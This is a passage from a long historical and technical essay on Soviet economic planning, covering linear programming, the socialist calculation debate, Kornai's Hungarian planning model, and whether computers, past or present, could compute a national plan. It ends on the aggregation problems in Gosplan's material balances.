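A linear programme picks the plan in the last line, which nobody can build because it calls for half a works in each town. Rounding each half up to a whole gives the most expensive of the three plans. With two towns a planner can compare every possibility, but forty possible sites allow about a trillion combinations of open and closed works. No general method solves all problems of this type efficiently. Some have a structure that makes them manageable, but Shalizi sees no reason to expect a national economy to have one.

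Prices fail here as well. If the single works charges 1 a tonne, the cost of making one more, it loses 60 a year, and a manager judged on profit would close it. If it charges 1.6 to cover its costs, it turns away customers who value a tonne at 1.3, although another tonne costs only 1 to make. Economies of scale are common in steel, power and railways, the industries Soviet planners cared about most. They cause problems for markets too, because, as Shalizi notes, they undermine the theorems on the efficiency of competitive markets and favour monopolies.

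A planner can make some allowance for the savings of mass production within one industry. *Mathematical Planning of Structural Decisions* (Kornai, 1975) describes how the Hungarian economist János Kornai and his group did this for the fifteen-year plan of Hungary's man-made fibre industry, using a non-linear model that they solved approximately. When the group went on to model the whole economy, it returned to linear relations.

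### Mises, Lange and Hayek

Since 1920, when the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises published *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, Western economists had been arguing about whether a state without markets could calculate at all. Mises accepted that people in a socialist state might trade consumer goods among themselves. But the state would own every mine and machine, so nobody would buy or sell them and they would have no prices. A private builder considering a railway can compare the cost of the iron, coal, machinery and labour with the money that the line will save on haulage. A socialist state would know the quantities but would have no common unit in which to compare them. Mises argued that hours of work could not serve as that unit, because they leave out scarce materials and treat different kinds of labour as alike.

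The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism*, published in two parts in 1936 and 1937. He argued that the prices planners needed were the terms on which people can have one thing instead of another, and that a planning board could set these without a market in machines. The board would announce prices, which managers would treat as fixed. Managers would choose the cheapest way of producing and expand output until one more unit cost as much as it sold for. Workers would choose their jobs, and households would choose what to buy. The board would then raise the price of any good that ran short and lower the price of any good that piled up, finding by trial and error the prices that balanced supply and demand.

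Friedrich Hayek, another Austrian, had objected in 1935 that a planning office would need to solve hundreds of thousands of equations. His deeper objection, in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), was that the facts a planner needs exist only in scattered pieces, in the heads of people who know their own time and place. A shipper, for example, makes a living from knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty. When tin becomes scarce, the higher price is enough to make its users save it, and they need not know whether a mine has failed or somebody has found a new use for the metal. Hayek had also argued in 1935 that much of an engineer's knowledge is a way of thinking that helps him solve new problems as they turn up, so he could not write the solutions down for the planning office beforehand.

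Linear programming answers Mises well, at least on logic. Given the technical facts and an objective, it can be used to calculate a price for every mine and machine-hour without any owner having to sell one, and the state could use those prices to cost its railway. Mises had allowed that an economy in which nothing changed could do without calculation, so his followers could reply that the real difficulty was supplying and updating the facts. Lange's planning board could hope to use the method to compute prices before any shortage reached the shops.

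Linear programming does not answer Hayek's argument about knowledge. A linear programme starts with the table of inputs and outputs, the list of resources and the objective already in one place, which Hayek said no planner could achieve. Computers helped only with his earlier objection, that there were too many equations to solve. In an essay published in 1967, Lange dismissed that objection by saying that a computer would now solve them in less than a second. In the part of his book that dates from 1965, Kornai also thought that electronic data processing and better algorithms had done much to overcome it. But he called the idea that computers could plan an economy in every detail a naive belief of the twentieth century, like the nineteenth century's unlimited faith in the market.

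### Labour and value

Soviet economists had a different, doctrinal objection to shadow prices, which officials had already raised against Vallander's letter. Marx's theory traced all value to labour, but in the two-machine factory, a shift on one machine was worth 13.3 pairs of parts and a shift on the other 20, even if both took one operator the same number of hours. To an orthodox Marxist, the difference looked like value created by a machine.

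Kantorovich tried to show that his valuations did not conflict with the labour theory of value. In an appendix to his 1959 book, he proved that in an optimal plan the valuations of goods are proportional to the labour they require, once the calculation includes indirect effects on the rest of the plan. Shalizi observes that the proof works equally well for any other scarce input. Suppose a loaf is worth 2 points in the objective, an hour of labour 0.5 and a kilowatt-hour 0.1. The loaf is then worth 4 hours of labour, but also 20 kilowatt-hours, so the same mathematics would support an electricity theory of value. Shalizi finds it hard to believe that such a good mathematician missed this, and suspects that the passage was ideological cover. Western economists who knew Kantorovich's work, and at least one Soviet colleague, were also unsure whether he meant it sincerely.

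Kantorovich had reason to present his method in Marxist terms. Boldyrev and Düppe traced the history of an article in which he reconciled it with Marx. He wrote the article in 1943, and a leading Marxist journal rejected it in 1945. In 1957 he sent it to *Voprosy ekonomiki*, the main Soviet economics journal, which asked for four revisions and at least twice destroyed proofs that were ready to print. An abridged version came out only after the president of the Academy of Sciences intervened. Kantorovich avoided the word "price", called his multipliers "objectively determined valuations", and put most of the mathematics of his 1959 book into appendices. Marxist doctrine also made research on investment awkward. To compare a power station that pays off in three years with a dam that pays off in fifteen, a planner needs some measure of what capital yields, but under Marxist theory capital could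 not be productive.

At the April 1960 conference Andrei Kolmogorov, the most eminent Soviet mathematician, told economists not to fear a formal resemblance between their equations and those of bourgeois theory, because the same mathematics applies to every problem of this type. The following year an American economist, Robert Campbell, helped Kantorovich's opponents by arguing in print that Kantorovich's ideas would oblige Soviet economists to break free of Marxism. The Lenin Prize committee turned down nominations of Kantorovich in 1960 and 1963. In 1964 two political economists, Kronrod and Boyarsky, wrote to *Izvestia* that any theory which treated land or equipment as a source of value alongside labour contradicted economic reality. Fourteen economists signed a letter to *Pravda* against the prize, and two mathematicians wrote a reply, but the paper printed neither. In 1965 the committee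 gave the prize jointly to Kantorovich, the Leningrad economist Viktor Novozhilov and Vasily Nemchinov, a statistician who had died the year before.

Doctrine was only part of the reason planners took so long to try the methods. The historian Alexei Safronov, in *Академия наук и новые подходы к планированию народного хозяйства в СССР* (2024) ("The Academy of Sciences and new approaches to economic planning in the USSR"), puts the delay at about twenty years and stresses that Kantorovich and Novozhilov could not build a coalition. Nemchinov built one by heading committees, editing a three-volume collection that presented mathematics as compatible with Marxism, and bringing in computer builders and factory directors, who each had something to gain. The open conflict died down after the prize, and by then the mathematical economists had their own institute and had promised a great deal.

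### Prices in place of commands

They made their promises when central control was in trouble. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev, the Party leader, had moved most of industry from the ministries to regional economic councils, which looked after their own regions first. In May 1958, ten of the 67 councils in the Russian republic had still not told its planning office what they meant to build that year. According to Safronov, 5,000 people from the regions came to that office in two months of 1959 to press for decisions. Khrushchev did not want the ministries back. The economists at the Academy offered him a way to keep the regions in line without them, by choosing prices so that an enterprise seeking the highest profit would produce exactly what the country needed.

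TsEMI, directed by Nikolai Fedorenko, became the home of this idea. At a round table of economists and mathematicians in 1964, speakers announced that such prices could be computed, and the editors of the proceedings added notes that made the few sceptics look backward. Nemchinov had already published a version in 1963. In his scheme, enterprises would report what they could produce and at what cost. Planners would feed these reports into one enormous optimisation and distribute the work through state orders instead of commands. When conditions at the enterprises changed, the planners would recalculate the whole plan. Directors would otherwise run their enterprises as they liked.

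TsEMI's staff developed these proposals into the System of Optimal Functioning of the Economy, or SOFE. Planners would compute the best national plan, turn its shadow prices into the prices enterprises paid and received, and leave most decisions to managers pursuing profit. The scheme appealed to people who wanted firmer central planning, because the centre would compute the prices, and to people who wanted less of it, because managers would make most of the decisions. Safronov thinks this flexibility won it much of its support. It would also have moved the job of drawing up plans from Gosplan to the Academy. In May 1963 Gosplan ordered that the new methods play a large part in preparing the 1966–1970 plan, but after Khrushchev fell in October 1964 the government restored a unified Gosplan and the arrangement with the academics collapsed.

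Kantorovich himself was doubtful. Joseph Romanovsky, his son-in-law and colleague, told Boldyrev and Düppe that Kantorovich considered the expectations of TsEMI exaggerated, especially those for SOFE. After moving to Moscow in 1971, Kantorovich worked on transport and innovation and left work on the economy as a whole to others.

### Dividing the calculation

Even enthusiasts knew they could not put every workshop into a single programme. In 1960, George Dantzig and Philip Wolfe published a way of splitting a large linear programme into parts in the United States. Kornai and the mathematician Tamás Lipták circulated another in Budapest in May 1962. Hungary's planners had begun to use input-output tables, which record how much each branch of the economy uses of the other branches' products. *Two-Level Planning* (Kornai and Lipták, 1963) explained that planners can use such tables to check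 whether a plan is consistent, but not to find the best one.

Both methods can be applied to a simple case, again with invented figures. The centre has 100 tonnes of steel for two branches. In machine-building, each of the first 40 tonnes adds 4 points to the plan's objective, and each further tonne goes to less urgent work and adds 1 point. Construction can use up to 80 tonnes, each adding 3 points. Someone who saw all these figures would give 40 tonnes to machine-building and 60 to construction, for a total of 340 points. The centre, however, knows only how much steel it has.

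In the Dantzig-Wolfe method the centre sends out prices and the branches return plans:

1. The centre begins with a price of zero. Machine-building asks for 100 tonnes and offers 220 points. Construction asks for 80 tonnes and offers 240.
2. The centre cannot supply both, so it solves a small programme of its own to decide what fraction of each proposal to accept. Construction offers 3 points a tonne and machine-building 2.2 on average. The centre therefore accepts the whole of construction's proposal and a fifth of machine-building's, for 284 points. Another tonne would go to machine-building's proposal, so the new price of steel is 2.2.
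3. At this price machine-building gives up its less urgent work. It now asks for 40 tonnes and offers 160 points. Construction repeats its proposal.
4. The centre accepts all of machine-building's new proposal and three quarters of construction's. This uses 100 tonnes and yields 340 points. The price rises to 3.
5. At 3, neither branch has a plan that would improve the total, and the calculation ends.

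The branches never had to describe their workshops. They reported only how much steel each proposal needed and how many points it would earn.

Kornai and Lipták reversed the direction. Their centre sends out quotas, each branch works out its own best plan within its quota, and it reports the shadow price, or what one more tonne would add. The centre averages all the prices it has received from each branch so far and provisionally assigns all the steel to the branch with the higher average. It then takes the average of this and all its previous assignments as the next set of quotas. Starting from equal shares, the example runs like this:

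| Round | Machine-building, tonnes | Construction, tonnes | Price from machine-building | Price from construction | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 1 | 3 | 320 |
| 2 | 25 | 75 | 4 | 3 | 325 |
| 3 | 16.7 | 83.3 | 4 | 0 | 306.7 |
| 4 | 37.5 | 62.5 | 4 | 3 | 337.5 |
| 5 | 50 | 50 | 1 | 3 | 320 |

After the first round, construction reports the higher price, so the centre provisionally gives it all the steel. Averaging this with the equal shares gives construction 75 and the other branch 25. By the third round, construction has more steel than it can use and reports a price of zero. The total moves up and down, and in the fifth round it is back where it started. Lipták proved that repeating the procedure nevertheless brings the plan as close to the best one as desired. The proof treats planning as a game in which the centre chooses quotas and the branches choose prices.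 At each step, the centre can calculate the most it could still gain by continuing, and stop when that is small.

In the full model the quotas covered materials and labour as well, and each branch had to supply a set quantity of its product. Kornai meant the method to imitate the way Hungarian planners already worked, with the centre sending down targets and the branches replying with counter-proposals. It also needed little computing power at the centre, which only had to compare and average. In the Dantzig-Wolfe method, the centre has to solve a programme with a row for every shared resource and every branch, and in the mid-1960s Hungarian machines could handle only about a hundred rows. But that method reaches the optimum in a finite number of steps and never makes the plan worse on the way, which mattered to planners, who already had an official plan and wanted an early improvement on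 it.

These procedures partly answered Hayek's objection, since local detail could stay with the branches. But each branch still had to express what it knew as coefficients and report truthfully. Other economists, including Edmond Malinvaud in France, devised similar schemes. Andreff (2026) concludes in *Edmond Malinvaud and the theory of decentralised planning* that Malinvaud's models influenced neither French planning nor the reforms in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe.

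### Why the right price is not enough

The steel example also shows a flaw in the hope that prices could replace commands. At the optimal price of 3, the machine-building sector would buy exactly 40 tonnes. Construction pays 3 for each tonne and earns 3 from it, so it has no reason to prefer 60 tonnes to 80, or to none. Only the central planners know that the plan requires construction to take 60.

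Adjusting the price does not help. At 2.99, construction firms order all 80 tonnes they can use and the country is 20 tonnes short, while at 3.01 they order nothing and 60 tonnes are left over. Lange's planning board would raise the price after each shortage and lower it after each surplus, so it would keep alternating between shortage and surplus and never balance the plan.

This is a general property of linear plans. At the shadow prices, every activity in the best plan earns just enough to pay for the resources it uses, and no activity makes a profit. If one did, expanding it would improve the plan. An enterprise can therefore see which activities lose money, but often not how much to run those that break even. The foreman in charge of machine A had the same problem. If each further tonne were worth slightly less to construction than the one before, a single price would be enough to determine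 the right amount. The difficulty therefore comes from the model's linearity, which was also what made a national calculation thinkable.

The promise made at the 1964 round table therefore went further than the mathematics justified. Nemchinov's version partly avoids this problem, because his planners would also have placed orders for specific quantities. But such an order would have looked much like a command to an enterprise that could not refuse it.

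### The Hungarian trial

Hungary, a country of about ten million people, seriously tested economy-wide optimisation. From 1964 Kornai led a team that modelled the 1966–1970 five-year plan. Its core of economists and computing staff had occasional help from 150 to 200 people at about thirty institutions, all of them volunteers. The model covered 491 products, most of them categories such as bricks or canned meat, in 52 of the 74 branches of the economy that the statistical office listed. It left out metallurgy and transport because the team could not find people to model them.

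For each product, the model allowed a choice between old, rebuilt and new plant, and between trade with socialist and with capitalist countries. This came to 2,424 variables and 2,055 constraints. Of the constraints, 1,898 each applied to only one of the model's 46 sectors, and just 67 linked different ministries, so the model was a good candidate for splitting into parts.

Both methods of splitting the problem were too slow on the computers the team had. Kornai instead used a rougher version of the Dantzig-Wolfe procedure. The computer improved the official plan step by step, and planners examined the results between rounds, with no guarantee of reaching the optimum. Some calculations for single sectors and ministries were ready in time to be useful. Those for the whole economy came after the government had approved the plan, and the work ended only in 1968.

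The team calculated 22 variants of the national plan. When the model maximised consumption, the result for 1970 was 5.2 per cent higher than in the official plan. When it maximised the trade balance with capitalist countries, more than half of the products that could be compared stayed within 5 per cent of their official targets, but 172 of the 491 moved by more than 20 per cent or appeared in only one of the two plans. The model left out fixed costs and uncertainty, and nobody carried out the variants to see whether they would work.

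The trial was more informative about trade-offs. Replacing one worker with machinery took about 59,000 forints of investment when employment was at its highest and 1.2 million when it was at its lowest, so a planner who assumed a fixed rate between capital and labour would have made large errors.

It also showed how much the prices depended on the objective. The team calculated how many roubles of its trade balance with socialist countries Hungary would have to give up to gain one dollar in trade with capitalist ones. One calculation gave 20 roubles when the model maximised the dollar balance, but the figure was 1.33 when it minimised employment. An enterprise using these figures to decide where to sell its goods would reach opposite conclusions, though the factories were the same in both calculations. The prices could also jump within a single series of runs. The shadow price of labour was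 zero when employment was at its upper limit, because one more worker would have saved no investment, yet the last 16,000 workers before that limit had saved an average of 59,000 forints each.

In the chapters he added to his book in 1972, Kornai argued against two proposals for using such models. One would have computers work out detailed production orders, and the other would have them set prices and leave the rest to profit-seeking enterprises, much as SOFE proposed. Kornai called both "Computopia", a word he took from the economist Egon Neuberger. He wrote that nobody could keep the billions of figures up to date when building and testing one model took months or years. Shadow prices changed too much with the choice of objective and constraints to govern daily trade, and the people who supplied the data had interests of their own. He also warned against treating the algorithms as descriptions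 of real planning, since all of them assumed away economies of scale, uncertainty, distorted reports and conflicts over the goal.

He still saw a use for the mathematics. He wanted the market to regulate daily production, and planners to use linked models for investment over five years or more. When comparing projects, the planners would treat shadow prices as one piece of evidence among others. He expected the centre and the branches to exchange figures two to four times while drawing up such a plan, and thought it impossible to ask them for the hundreds of rounds that an exact solution might take.

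## Could any computer have calculated the plan?

Kornai's team had to split up a model of 491 products because Hungarian computers could not solve it whole. Soviet planners had bigger machines, but few of them, and they had millions of products to plan.

### The machines

In 1967 the Soviet Union had 1,470 computers in use, while the United States had more than 40,000. *On the Fate of Computing Equipment Production and Automated Control Systems Creation* takes these figures from Party archives, which it uses to trace the government's decisions. Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, reported that American industry built 22 times as many computers as Soviet industry, with 65 times the total computing power. The average new Soviet machine was therefore about a third as powerful as an American one.

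On 30 December 1967 the Council of Ministers issued a secret decree meant to close the gap. Historians have often blamed it for ending Soviet computer design in favour of copying. The full text became available only in 2025, and Bodrova, Kalinov and Krasivskaya (2025) found in *The Decree of the Council of Ministers of the USSR* that the government had planned a large expansion of domestic production. Industry was to make 24,300 computers between 1968 and 1975, build 40 new factories and rebuild 56. The Ministry of Radio Industry alone was to make 800 machines of thirteen types in 1970. Soviet computers were often incompatible, so the decree also provided for a common series called Ryad ("row"), whose models would all run the same programs. Its designers based it on the American IBM System/360.

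By June 1969, a Party official reported, funds had fallen to little more than a third of the planned level. In March 1971, only three of the 12 computer factories planned for the previous five years were close to completion. In *Production of Computing Technology in USSR*, Bodrova, Kalinov and Krasivskaya (2026) think that the leaders chose to copy foreign machines mainly because they needed the money for new oil and gas fields.

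According to Gosplan's own report for 1971, the factories beat the plan for computing equipment by 14.4 per cent, measured in roubles, mostly by delivering more components to one another and making extra small machines for engineering calculations. They made 17 BESM-6s, the fastest Soviet computer in serial production, and 450 Minsk-32s, a medium-sized machine. The Minsk-32s shipped with the minimum set of attachments because there were too few printers, tape drives and other external devices.

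The first Ryad machines were late and incomplete. The factories made five of the 20 due in 1971. The next year, organisations under the instrument-making ministry received six but could not use any of them because the makers had supplied no software. The model cost 50% more than the Minsk-32, which was more powerful. However, the Ryad machines could be very good copies of the IBM 360. According to *Soviet Computers and Cybernetics* (Gilbert, 1980), a US Army study based largely on the Soviet press, the American company Control Data bought a Ryad computer in 1975 and ran programs written for an IBM 360 on it without any changes.

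Glushkov wrote in 1966 that computer processors worked dependably but the external devices broke down "practically every day". According to a 1968 article, users often got less than half of the available work out of their machines. Some factory directors wanted a computer for prestige and had little use for it once it arrived.

Gilbert puts the number of installed computers in 1976 at more than 25,000, with over 5,000 new ones a year. If that is right, the industry came near the decree's numerical target, perhaps a year late, even without most of the new factories. However, the number of machines is a poor measure of capacity for planning, because a small engineering computer and a BESM-6 each count as one.

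### What would fit in a BESM-6

The BESM-6 carried out roughly 800,000 instructions a second. In 1971 it came with a main memory of 32,000 words, each able to hold one number, and users were asking for twice that.

Memory limits the size of a linear programme more sharply than speed does. Dantzig's simplex method starts with a workable plan and improves it step by step, each time bringing in one activity and dropping another. A common version keeps a square table of numbers with a row and a column for every constraint, and revises the table at each step. Suppose that revising one number takes five instructions and that the method needs two steps for every constraint, which is a reasonable rule of thumb. The BESM-6 would then have needed:

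| Constraints | Numbers in the table | BESM-6 memories filled | Time for the arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 22,500 | 0.7 | 42 seconds |
| 2,000 | 4 million | 125 | 28 hours |
| 10,000 | 100 million | 3,125 | 145 days |

A problem with 150 constraints, ample for a plywood trust, fits in memory and takes under a minute to solve. A plan with one constraint for each of Gosplan's roughly 2,000 annual balances would take little more than a day of arithmetic, but the computer would also have to move 4 million numbers to and from tapes or magnetic drums, the devices that broke down most often, at each of 4,000 steps. Programmers could have avoided much of this transfer by storing only the nonzero numbers. A skilled team with a BESM-6 to itself could therefore probably have optimised a national plan at the level of detail in Gosplan's own balances.

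Such a plan would still have had only one line for "rolled metal". The time this method takes grows with the cube of the number of constraints, so ten times as many balances take a thousand times as long. Kossov remembered a further 10,000 balances at the supply committee, and calculating them this way would have taken about five months, which is too long for an annual plan.

### Millions of years

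In *The Economics of Feasible Socialism*, the British economist Alec Nove put the number of distinct products in the Soviet Union in 1983 at 12 million, counting each type of ball-bearing, design of cloth and size of brown shoe separately. Close to 50,000 industrial establishments made them. Later writers most often use the 12 million figure for the size of the full problem, though a count of products does not by itself determine the computing time needed. For *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, Shalizi checked Nove's sources but could not tell whether it included services.

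A more dramatic claim is that solving the equations for a plan of Ukraine alone would occupy the whole population of the world for millions of years. Cockshott, in *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*, repeats it from Nove, who was quoting a Soviet economist. Cockshott does not name the economist or give the calculation, but we can estimate roughly how many equations it must have assumed. Solving n equations by the schoolbook method of eliminating one unknown at a time takes about n³/3 multiplications. If 3.5 billion people, the world's population in the late 1960s, each did one multiplication every ten seconds for 2,000 hours a year, they would do about 2.5 × 10²¹ multiplications in a million years, enough to solve some 20 million equations.

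So the claim is about right for solving a problem of that size by hand when every product may depend directly on every other. But it is a poor guide to what a computer can do, because a machine that performs 10¹⁵ multiplications a second would finish the same work in a month.

Another figure, a hundred million years, comes from Francis Spufford's novel *Red Plenty*. One of its characters recalls with pleasure a paper that demolished Glushkov's plan for a computer to run the physical economy. The paper supposedly treated the economy as a system with 50 million variables and 5 million constraints, and calculated how long the best available machine would need. The passage is fiction, so it is not evidence that anybody published such a result, but the figure is a fair guess. At the rates in the table above, a BESM-6 would need about 50 million years to handle 5 million constraints.

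### Shalizi's thousand years

Shalizi made the most careful version of the argument in 2012, using modern computers and better algorithms. He began with interior-point methods. The simplex method moves along the edge of the set of possible plans, whereas these methods cut through the middle of it. Their guaranteed number of steps is proportional to

(*m* + *n*)^1.5 × *n*² × log(1/ε)

where *n* is the number of variables, *m* the number of constraints and ε the error that the planner will accept. If *n* and *m* both grow a thousandfold, the first factor grows by 1,000^1.5 and the second by 1,000². Together they grow by 1,000^3.5, or about 30 billion.

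At the time, good commercial software could solve a problem with 12 or 13 million variables on a desktop computer in a few minutes. Shalizi generously allowed one second. This would be enough for a plan with one variable for each of Nove's 12 million products, but a plan also has to specify where the goods are. A winter coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow, so coats in the two cities need separate variables. With only a thousand locations, the plan has 12 billion variables and would take 30 billion times as long to compute, or about a thousand years.

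He also ruled out several ways round the result. Settling for a rougher plan saves very little, because the amount of work depends only on the logarithm of the error. Accepting an error of one in a hundred instead of one in a million cuts the work by two thirds. As far as anybody knew, computing only the shadow prices was no easier than computing the whole plan, so SOFE would not have escaped the problem. Faster hardware would help eventually, but a machine 30 billion times as fast is about 35 doublings away, or half a century if computing power kept doubling at its old pace.

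### Testing the estimate

The formula gives an upper limit on the steps needed for any linear programme, including the most awkward, and real problems can need far fewer. Shalizi's own starting point is an example. With 12 million variables and as many constraints, the formula gives 1.7 × 10²⁵ steps, leaving out the logarithm. A desktop computer doing 100 billion steps a second would need about five million years for that, but the software solved the problem in minutes.

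The limit was therefore too high by a factor of hundreds of billions at the one point where we can compare it with experience. Shalizi took the time from real software and the rate of growth from the worst case, and the answer depends heavily on that rate. If one second's work grows a thousandfold in size, the new time is:

| Work grows in proportion to | Time for 12 billion variables |
|---|---|
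| *n*^3.5 | 1,000 years |
| *n*^2.5 | 1 year |
| *n*^1.5 | 9 hours |
| *n* | 17 minutes |

Theorists have proved better worst-case rates since 2012, but for planning it matters more that most entries in a national table of inputs and outputs are zero. A shoe factory, for example, uses leather, thread and glue, but few of the economy's other products. Cockshott expected the average product to need only hundreds of direct inputs. A full square table for 12 million products would take up about 10¹⁵ bytes, and at the price he gave of $1,000 per million bytes, the memory would have cost a trillion dollars. A list of only the non-zero entries would fit in a computer costing a few million dollars.

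Shalizi considered whether special structure could make the planning problem easier to solve, but he concentrated on problems that split into separate pieces. He rightly rejected that hope for a whole economy, since every industry needs labour. However, a table of what each industry needs from the others can be nearly empty even if the economy doesn't split. Steelmakers need coal and coal mines need steel, and through a few such links almost everything depends on almost everything else. An algorithm that follows the links can save an enormous amount of arithmetic without ignoring any of them.

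Cockshott's own algorithm for balancing a plan starts with a target for each product and stocks of materials spread at random among industries. It then repeatedly moves materials from industries that are ahead of their targets to those that are behind. For a million products with a hundred inputs each, he estimated 10 to 100 billion steps, which the fastest computers of the time could do within a minute or so. That supports his point that balancing a detailed plan is feasible, but his problem is easier than Kantorovich's. Each product is made by only one industry, with fixed proportions of inputs, so the program never has to choose which machine should make it. In trials on randomly generated economies, the first version also stopped with usable materials left over, and he had to add random disturbances to keep it from getting stuck.

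### Repeated passes

Newer methods keep the choices and still use only the non-zero entries. NVIDIA, the chip maker, lists three main ways of solving linear programmes: the simplex method, interior-point (or "barrier") methods, and a recent one called PDLP, which suits graphics processors. PDLP is a first-order method, meaning that it uses only the current slopes of the problem and never solves a large system of equations. In its basic form, each pass has two parts:

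1. The computer expands activities that earn more than their inputs cost at current prices and shrinks those that earn less, by an amount proportional to the difference.
2. It raises the price of each resource that the plan overuses and lowers the price of each that it underuses. In judging use, it assumes that the latest change in the plan will happen once more.

This is close to what Lange wanted his planning board to do, except that nothing moves until the calculation is over. The method also avoids the trap in the steel example, where construction would order 80 tonnes at a price just under 3 and none at a price just above it. Suppose that construction's allocation changes by 10 tonnes for each point between the price and 3, and that the price changes by 0.05 for each tonne of excess or shortfall. Machine-building follows the same rule for its first 40 tonnes, worth 4 points each, and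 we can leave out its less urgent work. Starting from nothing, the passes go like this:

| Pass | Machine-building, tonnes | Construction, tonnes | Price of steel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 30 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 40 | 55 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 40 | 67.5 | 3.25 |
| 7 | 40 | 61.3 | 3.25 |
| 9 | 40 | 58.1 | 2.94 |
| 12 | 40 | 60.3 | 2.98 |

The figures spiral in towards the right answer, 60 tonnes at a price of 3. Construction cannot jump from 80 tonnes to none, because each pass allows only a limited change.

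Each pass uses every non-zero entry twice, once to work out costs and once to work out the use of resources, with one multiplication and one addition each time. If each of Shalizi's 12 billion variables has ten entries, there are 120 billion entries and each pass takes 480 billion operations. If the method needs 10,000 passes, the total is about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations. A computer that performs a trillion operations a second would finish in 80 minutes. The BESM-6 would have taken about 190 years, and storing the entries would have filled the memories of nearly 4 million such machines, of which the factory built 355.

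This estimate depends on its assumptions as much as the thousand-year estimate did, and several of them make the planners' task look easier. If each product needs a hundred inputs, as Cockshott supposed, the calculation takes 13 hours instead of 80 minutes. The 12 billion variables also cover only what is made or held in each place, not shipments between places. A thousand places form about a million ordered pairs, so allowing every good to travel between every pair adds 12 trillion variables with two entries each, and the calculation takes about 11 days. Planners could avoid most of that with the method Kantorovich and Zalgaller used for cutting patterns, adding a route only when the difference in price between two places exceeds the cost of transport. Planning each month separately, rather than the year as a whole, would make the problem twelve times as large.

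The number of passes is the weakest assumption. Information about a shortage moves only one link along the chain of suppliers in each pass, and first-order methods can converge slowly when some numbers in the table are far larger than others. A million passes instead of 10,000 would take five and a half days instead of 80 minutes. Stopping early leaves gaps in the plan. An error of 0.1 per cent in a steel balance of 105 million tonnes would leave buyers expecting 105,000 tonnes that will not be delivered.

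All of this applies only to plans whose quantities can be fractions. Decisions to open or close a whole factory, like those in the paint example, remain hard however quickly the linear part runs. Planners would also still have to choose the objective and collect the data. Within those limits, the thousand-year estimate is no longer a good reason to think a detailed linear plan is impossible to compute. The calculation would more likely take hours, days or weeks on a large modern installation, though this estimate rests on a count of operations, which is weaker evidence than a finished run on a real economy's data.

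### The algorithm of November 2026

Mathematicians had meanwhile been asking whether the number of steps needed to solve a linear programme must depend on how many digits the data contain. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as *n*², rather than growing like 2ⁿ, which doubles with each extra variable. Since Leonid Khachiyan's work on the ellipsoid method, mathematicians had known that linear programmes can be solved in weakly polynomial time. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that this limit depends on the number of variables, the number of constraints and the number of bits needed to write down the data. If a planner changes the coal norm for steel from 0.8 to 0.8137, the guaranteed limit on the number of steps goes up, even though the economy has no more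 products than before.

The number of arithmetic steps in a strongly polynomial algorithm is bounded by a polynomial in the numbers of variables and constraints. Éva Tardos found such an algorithm in 1985 for minimum-cost circulations, a family that includes freight problems like those of Tolstoi and Kantorovich. In October 2026, *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* still described it as an open question whether one exists for linear programmes in general. On 24 November OpenAI released an AI-generated algorithm that settled the question.

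The same release included a result about the simplex method. The possible plans of a linear programme form a many-sided solid, and the textbook simplex method moves along its edges from corner to corner until it reaches the best plan. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that any two corners are joined by a short path, meaning one whose length grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, reports that the conjecture has been disproved. Some solids have corners with no short path between them, so the textbook method cannot be fast on every problem.

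Huiberts sees little practical importance in the disproof. The smallest example has 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions, and no plan will ever have that many variables. Working simplex programs also differ from the textbook method by shifting the constraints slightly, among other tricks. Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that a simplex method with shifted constraints runs in polynomial time.

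The strongly polynomial algorithm matters more in principle, because it settles whether the difficulty of linear programming depends only on the size of the problem. It does not mean that anybody can now solve larger problems, since "polynomial" covers very slow methods as well as fast ones. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way to Optimize* (2025) recalls that when Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng proved in 2001 that the simplex method takes polynomial time on slightly randomised data, their limit on the running time included a term raised to the power of 30. Even a method that took only *n*² steps would need 1.4 × 10²⁰ of them for 12 billion variables, or more than four years at a trillion a second. PDLP is fast because it exploits the empty spaces in the table, which an algorithm with a general guarantee need not do.

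The new guarantee is most valuable when the data have very many digits and the answer must be exact, which is seldom the case in planning. A norm for the coal used per tonne of steel, for example, is an average over many furnaces and has perhaps three meaningful digits.

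## Did the planners have the figures they needed?

A fast enough computer would still have needed data on what it took to make each product, what resources the country had and what people wanted. Managers falsified some of the figures that reached Gosplan because they benefited from doing so, but many figures would have been wrong or missing even if everyone had reported honestly.

### One line for many products

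Grebnev worked in the Gosplan system between 1970 and 1986. In *Советская экономика* ("The Soviet economy"), he puts the number of material balances in an annual plan at 3,000 to 5,000, which is more than Kushnirsky or Kossov counted. But the economy had millions of products, so a typical balance still had to cover hundreds or thousands of them.

Combining products in one balance does little harm if users can replace one with another. Kushnirsky reported that planners found the combined balance of fuel and energy especially helpful for this reason. They converted coal, oil and gas into tonnes of "conventional fuel" according to the heat each gives. But a coke oven needs coking coal, and gas with the same heat content cannot replace it. Grebnev thought such totals were good enough only for a first, rough comparison of resources and needs.

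His own example is a balance with 100,000 lorries to share out. Builders need tippers, concrete mixers and mobile cranes, fire brigades need fire engines, and haulage firms need something else again. Nobody can divide the 100,000 sensibly without a separate balance for each type. Kushnirsky considered rolled metal probably the most important case of this kind. Suppose, with invented figures, that the balance for rolled metal looks like this:

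| Million tonnes | Produced | Needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sheet | 40 | 50 |
| Beams and rails | 60 | 50 |
| **All rolled metal** | **100** | **100** |

Total steel supply equals total demand, but factories are 10 million tonnes short of sheet and there is a surplus of beams and rails. A computer given only those totals would not detect the problem.

Officials did break down some of the totals. The Council of Ministers approved the coal balance as a whole, with separate figures for the main coalfields, and Gosplan then broke it down by grade and quality. But for many other goods, the detail came only with the allocation plans, after planners had set output targets. According to Kushnirsky, factories then often had to take whatever material was available instead of the one they needed, so they used more of it, their costs rose and their products got worse.

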